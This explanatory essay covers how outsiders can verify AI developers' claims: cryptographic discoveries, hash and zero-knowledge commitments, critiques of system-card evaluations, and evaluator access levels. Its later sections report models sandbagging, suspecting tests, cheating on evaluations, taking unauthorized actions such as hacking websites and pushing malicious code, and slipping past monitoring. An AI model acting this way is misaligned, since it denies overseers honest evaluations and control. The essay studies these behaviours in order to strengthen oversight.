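Few mathematical claims get as much early checking as OpenAI's result did. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). By the end of November, researchers had used OpenAI's result to devise slightly faster attacks on some cryptographic problems.

Anthropic also stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Researchers cannot confirm the date or the absence of human input by studying the algorithm.

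### The elliptic-curve seeds

Much of the internet's security relies on equations called elliptic curves. The US government adopted a set of standard curves in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the "seed" numbers used to generate them but had not explained where the seeds came from, so some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness in the curves. Human searchers looking for the source had relied on an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

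In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had found the origin of the curves' seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, which had started from the time on a computer's clock.

This case is close to ideal for an outside checker, who can start the same generator at the same time and compare its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so someone who tried a trillion combinations of generator and starting time would have only about one chance in 2^120 of matching a given seed by luck. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

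His check established where the numbers came from. It also made a secret weakness much less plausible but did not completely rule one out, because somebody could have run the generator repeatedly until it produced a curve they liked. The half-hour figure still depends on Anthropic's word.

### The weaknesses nobody would name

Less than seven weeks later, on December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Valsorda tried to work out from the wording of the notice which algorithms were affected.

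Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on December 5 in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the main US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

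*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as confirmation that the companies' unreleased models had found the flaws. The statement is more cautious and credits researchers who were testing models, which could mean anything from a model working alone to a specialist using one as an assistant. It also leaves open whether the two companies found the same weakness.

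The US government was in the best position to check, because the companies had reported the weaknesses to it. The NSA and two other agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went a little further. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use.

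Whitehouse would not identify them or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the British confirmation may be less independent than it appears. Whitehouse also referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, so he vouched for the mathematics but not for any AI model's role in it.

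Everyone else had to guess from the advisory's public wording. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the NSA wanted operators to look for certain 256-bit elliptic curves but still allowed larger curves and RSA, an older method, for some purposes. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curves and long RSA keys, so he would have expected to see them with or without a new attack. He added that the public wording could not show whether he or Valsorda was right.

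People with better sources did not agree either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes posts in which Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source of a break in P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. Soghoian (2026), who collected these reactions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy.

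Some of the disagreement may come from the word "broken". The best published attack on a 256-bit curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2^100, even though hardly anyone could run it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would fit Schneier's account. But without the algorithm and the number of steps it takes, an outside cryptographer cannot tell whether the result is a theoretical advance or an urgent practical threat.

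Outsiders cannot fully check whether the discovery is new, either. Bloom could search published papers for solutions to the Erdős problems, but some relevant codebreaking research is classified. Soghoian points out that only people with access to that research can know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them secret.

Anthropic had handled another discovery quite differently a few weeks earlier. On November 16, it shared new results about lattices, the mathematical objects behind the main post-quantum standards, with several outside cryptographers. These cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new independent body whose members include Green and Dan Boneh of Stanford University, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*. Anthropic published the results two weeks later, and CIRG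 released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

Because the cryptographers had the algorithm, they could estimate how many operations it would need. They found that breaking the smallest version of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, which makes the attack much slower than those already known. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Nobody outside the companies could make such an estimate for the weaknesses that the companies kept secret.

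Even here, part of Anthropic's account was hard to check. The company also reported finding no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. A failed search produces no program or proof to examine, and its value as evidence depends on how hard the company looked. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

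Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supported careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposed slowing the research itself, since adversaries may make the same discoveries and nobody can count on keeping mathematics inside one country or a few companies. VandeHei later reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so.

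Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement. Her argument supports their decision to look for weaknesses and gives them a reason to withhold details temporarily. It gives less support to long secrecy, because she attributes much of cryptography's strength to open inquiry and independent review. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography.

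### Publishing a hash first and the result later

A company that cannot yet publish a result, even if it has good reason to tell a government first, can still prove later that it had the result. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The procedure is simple:

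1. The company puts the result in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash of the file somewhere that records the date.
3. When it is safe to do so, it publishes the file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the earlier hash.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the words "P-256 is broken", an outsider could hash a few thousand candidate sentences until one matched.

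A matching hash shows that the file existed by the recorded date and that nobody has changed it since. If Anthropic had published a hash of its 3-SAT algorithm on October 16, anyone could confirm that it had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI released one. The First Proof organizers did something similar when they uploaded their encrypted answers before the test.

Until the company publishes the file, however, outsiders learn almost nothing, because the file could contain a mistaken proof or something unrelated. The company can also publish hashes of a hundred conflicting predictions and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, much like publishing only the best of many private test scores. To prevent this, it would have to number its hashes and commit to publishing the file behind each one by a fixed date. Even then, the hash would not show whether a model or a person had written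 the file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In the 1980s, Goldwasser helped invent a stronger tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Each curve has a public starting point, G. A private key is a whole number *x*, and the matching public key is the point Q = xG, which means G added to itself *x* times. Calculating Q from *x* is easy, but getting from Q back to *x* is supposed to be infeasible. Suppose a company claims that it can do this. Outsiders choose a point Q for which nobody knows *x*, perhaps by calculating it from next week's lottery numbers. The company finds *x* and then proves that it knows it:

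1. The company picks a random number *r* and sends the point R = rG.
2. The checker sends back a random number *c*.
3. The company replies with s = r + cx.
4. The checker confirms that sG = R + cQ.

Someone who does not know *x* can prepare a correct reply for only one value of *c*, so a cheater would almost certainly fail. The exchange reveals nothing about *x*, because anyone could invent numbers that fit the equation by choosing *s* and *c* first and then calculating R.

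In this example, the company could publish *x*, because the key belongs to nobody. Either way, it would show, without explaining its method, that it could solve the problem. But the company would have to carry out the attack, and if VandeHei's account is right, this may take more computing power than the companies have been willing to use.

If an attack takes too much computation to run, the company would have to prove a theorem about it. In principle, it could give a zero-knowledge proof that it has a Lean proof of a particular statement, such as "there is a method that finds a P-256 key in fewer than 2^100 steps". The checker would learn that Lean's kernel accepts the proof but would not see the method.

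The wording of the theorem would matter more than usual, because nobody could read the proof to find out what it showed. The example above is already true if the count of steps leaves out the work of preparing an enormous table in advance, so a useful version would have to include that work. Many attacks also rely on assumptions that mathematicians believe but have not proved, and the theorem would need to include them. For a long Lean proof, producing the zero-knowledge version could take a lot of computing.

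The theorem would also reveal which algorithm was weak and roughly how weak, and the companies and the government chose to keep that secret. The company could hide the algorithm's name by proving only that at least one of ten listed algorithms has such a weakness. This would confirm that the discovery is real but would not help anyone decide which systems to replace first.

Many of the most compact zero-knowledge systems depend on elliptic curves, and a company that can break those curves may be able to forge a proof. Its proof would need to use a system that relies on something else, such as hash functions.

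Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would show only that the company has the result, not how the company found it. A company could publish a hash of each run's records as soon as the run ended, which would keep it from secretly editing them later. But it could still leave out runs that went badly, and only someone with access to its computers or internal records could find them.

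## What outsiders can find in published reports

Developers publish hundreds of pages about models that few outsiders can test. In a desk review, a reader takes a conclusion from those pages and checks whether the published evidence supports it. This requires time and knowledge of the subject, but not a computing budget or access to the model.

In published reports, developers often conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help a beginner make a biological weapon. They rarely test that directly. They usually choose an easier task, and if the model fails it, they infer that it can't do the dangerous one either. This is called a rule-out test. It works only if the chosen task really is easier and the model clearly fails it, and a reader can often judge both from the report.

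### What a report must contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A desk reviewer most needs the following:

1. **The threshold.** Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and did the developer choose them before running the test?
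2. **A sample question and answer.** The developer can black out hazardous details but should say whether the sample is typical.
3. **A human baseline.** Who else took the test, under what conditions, and how well did they do?
4. **The elicitation.** Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools?
5. **The number of questions and runs,** with a margin of error.
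6. **The rule that leads from the scores to the conclusion,** including what results would have changed it.

A developer's rule for interpreting a test score often supports a firm conclusion only when the score falls on one side of a threshold. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, so the developer would have to test further.

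STREAM grades how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are, so a company can meet every criterion with a bad test as long as the report lets readers see that it is bad. The company can also keep hazardous details private if an independent body sees them and publicly vouches for them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before finishing their assessment, they invited each company to dispute it. All three reports failed the same seven criteria. None had a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion.

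The choice of comparison can change how a score looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison somewhat favors the model.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

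### OpenAI's biological tests in 2024

STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti made for reading such reports. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti (2024) examined the evidence on o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI had concluded that the model could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help a novice, who would also need coaching in the laboratory. If OpenAI had concluded that the model could meaningfully help novices, its policy would have delayed the release until safeguards had reduced the risk.

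OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests:

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: find errors in laboratory instructions | 74.5% (final version: 81%) | about 79% |
| Gryphon: obscure practical knowledge | 69.1% | not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios: plan the copying of DNA | 39.4% | 60% |

On ProtocolQA, the final model did about as well as experts who could search the web, so it had not clearly failed. OpenAI did not mention the experts' score, which Righetti found in the paper that introduced the test. Without an expert score for comparison, nobody could say whether 69% on the second test was good or bad.

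Only the third test showed a clear gap. But it may be harder than the work a novice would need help with, and failing it would then rule out very little. The model also lacked the DNA software that experts use. That may not have mattered much, because the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such tools and saw no clear effect on this test.

Righetti also noticed that four of the five scores OpenAI gave for Cloning Scenarios were exactly 39.4%, on a test with 41 questions. Sixteen correct answers out of 41 make 39.0% and 17 make 41.5%, so no single run on the full test can score 39.4%. OpenAI may have used a shorter version of the test, since 13 correct answers out of 33 make 39.4%, or it may have averaged several runs.

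OpenAI had described the three tests as an early indicator while it developed a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before that study was complete. In June 2025 its executives said they expected forthcoming models to reach the "high" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). That forecast does not show that o1-preview had reached that level. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether it had, and that perhaps OpenAI could not either.

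### High scores without an explanation

By 2025, models were scoring as well as experts on many of these tests, but developers still concluded that most of the models were safe. In June, Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on AI Lab Watch, compared the reasoning of three companies. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of the company's four biology tests and scored near the ceiling on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why these results still fell below its threshold for dangerous capability.

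Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that the model was weaker than Opus 4. But Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so a somewhat weaker model could have them too. Stein-Perlman found DeepMind's cyber scores low enough to suggest that its models were safe, though DeepMind did not say what score it would have considered concerning.

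Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic had concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours, but he argued in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that the company had not got the best out of the model. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for this model and 0.21 for its predecessor, while METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the difference.

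Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but later allowed only one try. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would pass 65% of the tasks under the earlier rule and 10% under the later one.

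Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers for Epoch AI. They were puzzled by Anthropic's trial of whether Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could cross the threshold. The scale may go higher, but Anthropic had not published the scoring rules.

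Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how a result in such a trial translates into real-world help, and it applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified because the tests could not settle the question.

### Did employees really become four times as productive?

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview passed nearly all of the automated tests that Anthropic had once used to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its employees' experience, and judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It admitted that it was difficult to show others the basis for this judgment.

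Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted both figures. Anthropic had not published the survey question or said what "productivity" meant. An employee who does today's tasks four times faster may be doing many tasks that were not worth doing before. Greenblatt guessed that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times faster. He called this a low-confidence estimate, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees.

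To check the second figure, he used a simple model of AI progress:

progress = ⅔ × L^a + ⅓

Here *L* is how many times faster employees work, and *a* is how much research depends on labor as opposed to computing power for experiments. The model assumes that two thirds of progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, which faster employees do not affect. Greenblatt's best guess for *a* was 0.55, but he found 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. His formula gives:

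| Value of *a* | Overall speed-up if staff work 4 times faster | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

A 40-fold requirement implies an *a* of about 0.25, lower than any value Greenblatt considered. Anthropic may have good reasons for such a number, or its survey may measure something other than *L*. But it had not published its model or the details of the survey. If *a* is 0.7, a true fourfold gain would have crossed Anthropic's warning line.

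Anthropic answered part of this in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7. It described the survey as an informal poll on the company's chat system with 130 responses, and said quick reactions to such a question were unlikely to be reliable. Greenblatt thanked the company in an updated copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. Commenters there compared two estimates from February 2026. In an earlier survey, employees had reported being about 2.5 times as productive on average with Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%. Both figures could be right if most of the time saved on individual tasks did not speed up the work as a whole.

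### The jump to Mythos Preview

The system card for Mythos Preview also reported that Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the new trend. The range is wide partly because the new trend included so few models. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and many of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are private.

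If AI assistance had caused the jump, Anthropic might have crossed its warning line. The company attributed the jump to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave more information to external reviewers.

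Other readers could examine only the supporting arguments. One was that any help from AI must have come from earlier models, so even a jump caused by AI would not show that Mythos Preview was responsible. Greenblatt thought this was backward, because if weaker models had already sped up the work a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Opus models were on the old trend line by August, and Mythos was several months ahead of it. That fits Anthropic's account of a single advance made by people, but it would also fit an unusually large training run. The graph cannot show whether people or AI did the work behind the jump.

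### Contradictions in the August risk report

Readers can also check a report for internal contradictions. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", but wrote that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Mowshowitz disagreed because one component of the total, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, was already rated "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one component. The inconsistency did not affect the final rating, but it suggested that Anthropic had not applied its own categories carefully.

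The rating had changed before. In June, Anthropic corrected the rating in the summary of its Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body. Mowshowitz notes that in August, Anthropic decided the rating in its February report should have been "low" too. He found no strict definition of either term, so readers could not work out what new evidence would justify a change.

His most concrete objection was to Anthropic's argument that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The second stage of its monitoring system, which filters out false alarms, cut them by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the real problems in two of the cases Anthropic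 reported.

Anthropic conceded in the report that it might be wrong about its models' ability to evade oversight. Mowshowitz complained that such concessions did not change the conclusions, though he still thought near-term catastrophic harm was unlikely. METR, which had the confidential version, reviewed the same argument in October.

### Missing, late and altered documents

The simplest check is whether a developer has published anything about its tests. Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had tested their models for biological risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta described its cyber tests of Llama in minimal detail and gave no numerical results. A company may have run good tests and kept them private, but then readers have no reason to rely on those tests.

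A document can also come too late to be useful. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy research group IAPS. A system card published at release comes after any harm the model has already done inside the company. IAPS adds that laws such as California's SB 53 now require reports on internal use, so a developer that fails to report could be breaking the law as well as a promise.

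A reader who wants to show that a release broke a company's own safety framework needs the version in force on the release date, because companies revise these frameworks. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to models that can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways a model could help. Anthropic had also said that one set of biology tests could no longer rule out danger from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic used those tests again in its Claude 4 report without mentioning this.

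The reader also needs evidence of what the company did. A missing document or a published score may be enough if the framework sets a clear requirement. But if the company promises only "adequate" safeguards, it can defend almost any release, and the records that might contradict it are usually private.

### When a bad argument has a true conclusion

Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's reasoning was wrong, but Stein-Perlman, who describes the case, thinks its conclusion was right.

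Someone reading Meta's report could have pointed out that it didn't show much effort to elicit the model's abilities, but only people who ran the model could discover how much that mattered. Similarly, Greenblatt could show that Anthropic had not justified its 40-fold figure, but he had no measurements to refute it.

Fuller reports would help only up to a point. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. A company could add these details in a page. Other materials are harder to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) notes that developers almost never release the reward models they use in training. Without them, outsiders cannot check some claims about how training changed a model.

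For the productivity claim, Greenblatt suggested that a third party survey or interview Anthropic's employees and managers and publish the results. Anthropic would have to give the third party access.

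## Levels of access for vetted researchers

Companies can give outside researchers very different levels of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to work. More of one does not fully make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator who has read everything about a model's training would still struggle to find a hidden trigger without seeing the model's internals, and could do little in three days even with full access to them.

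Even black-box access can give researchers much more than a customer gets. The company can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that it has not trained to refuse them. It can also show the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Useful information includes what was in the training data, which tools and instructions the released model has, how the company's own tests went and how its safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts of access into three levels:

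| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the raw chain of thought | Adds token probabilities and fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data | Adds full view of the model's internal calculations and fine-tuning toward any goal |
| Information | Topics in the training data, design of safeguards, the company's statements about its own tests | Adds a detailed description of the company's test methods | Adds full internal reports, test transcripts and the make-up of the training data |
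| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Tests it makes possible | Standard benchmarks, careful prompting, attempts to get past the safeguards | Training the model to bring out hidden abilities, measuring rare answers | Looking inside the model for signs that it is holding back, checking reported results against records |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the result |

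Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without much risk. AL3 is more speculative. Researchers have used white-box methods on downloadable models and found harmful behavior that ordinary questioning missed, but no external evaluator had yet tried them on a closed model.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published a scale in the same month that looks similar but measures something else. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence readers can place in an audit, which depends largely on how much the auditor had to take on trust:

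- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
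- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions.

An evaluator with AL3 access could still provide little assurance. If the company handed over a weaker model than the one it uses, the evaluator might study every part of it and reach the wrong conclusion. Conversely, an auditor checking whether a company protects its models from theft may not need to run a model at all, but does need to see records and interview staff.

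Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in AI companies, because many safety details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for public milestone notices, contributed to the paper, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

### What evaluators get in practice

Evaluators often get much less time than either paper recommends. Charnock and colleagues write that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. That may be too short even for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

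If evaluators get more time, the company may have to delay a release and assign staff to help them. The model may also change during a long evaluation, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI had provided the following for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is generous black-box access, with some of the information Charnock and colleagues list.

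METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluator's conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's self-assessment.

Government institutes have sometimes received more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and where they were known to fail.

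### Showing that a model cannot do something

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to do a dangerous task *n* times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The next table shows what the bound means for someone who can try the task 100 times and needs only one success.

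| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Even a thousand failures do not rule out a fair chance that a persistent attacker would succeed. If the claim is about a whole class of tasks, the evaluator also has to count tasks, not just attempts. Thirty failed attempts at each of ten tasks make 300 failures but cover only ten tasks. If those ten are a random sample of the class, the model might still be able to do up to about a quarter of it.

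Token probabilities can help when the dangerous answer is short. The chance that a model writes a particular sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an evaluator can directly calculate a chance as small as one in a million. Ruling out a chance that small by sampling would take about three million attempts. The calculation works less well for long tasks, which a model can complete in too many different ways to list.

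The bound also applies only to the elicitation the evaluator used. A different prompt, a better tool or more compute gives a different *p*, and the earlier failures are weak evidence about it, as the repeat of Meta's cyber tests showed.

Fine-tuning is one of the strongest forms of elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still contain the information needed to answer them. A little fine-tuning can undo the refusals, and the evaluator can then measure what the model is able to answer. This matters most if customers can fine-tune the model, in which case the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations recommends giving evaluators the same ability. It also matters if somebody might steal the model, since a thief could fine-tune it too.

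Fine-tuning can overstate what a model could already do, because it can teach the model something new. If an evaluator trains a model on a thousand worked solutions and it then succeeds, that does not show it could have succeeded before the training. One remedy is to train the model on related tasks and test it on the task in question.

### Models that hold back

All of this assumes that the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, breaks the link between failure and inability. Suppose it makes a real attempt in a share *a* of the tests and succeeds with chance *q* when it does. Its measured success rate is then *a* × *q*, and *n* failures show only that

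q < 3/(a × n)

If a model fails all 300 runs of a test and tries every time, its success rate is below 1%. If it tries in only a tenth of the runs, its success rate when it tries could be as high as 10%. If it never tries, the failures are no evidence of what it can do. The evaluator does not know *a*, the fraction of runs in which the model tries, and running more tests does not reveal it.

A model that holds back only in tests has to suspect that it is in one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily act on that suspicion, and results from a test of conduct may not carry over to tests of ability. But the suspicion makes good results much weaker evidence. If a model behaved well in 1,000 such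 runs, only about 40 would show what it does when it does not mention being tested. The upper bound on its rate of bad behavior in those conditions would then be about 7%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 runs would give. Even those 40 runs are doubtful, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Better access does not always resolve disagreements about why models behave as they do. After Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic and AISI each investigated, and both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

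METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. It took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more about a later model that looked much better behaved, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It thought that telling whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in an ordinary test before release.

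White-box access gives evaluators two partial remedies when a model may be failing on purpose. They can train a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in the model's internal calculations that tend to accompany holding back. They can also fine-tune the model to do the task as well as possible, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing deliberately. But fine-tuning usually requires examples of the task done well, and for the most worrying tasks there may be none that anyone can safely use.

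### Perplexity

An evaluator with the right access can check a claim about a number more easily than a claim that a model cannot do something. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that companies could share. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

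Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second and so on, then for a text of *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The log-perplexity is about 0.80 and the perplexity about 2.2, as if the model had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because the first stage of training, pretraining, consists of reducing it.

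Pachocki put the pretraining loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. He said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

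To check such a figure, an outsider needs:

1. **The model as it was after pretraining.** Companies then train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and they normally sell only the result.
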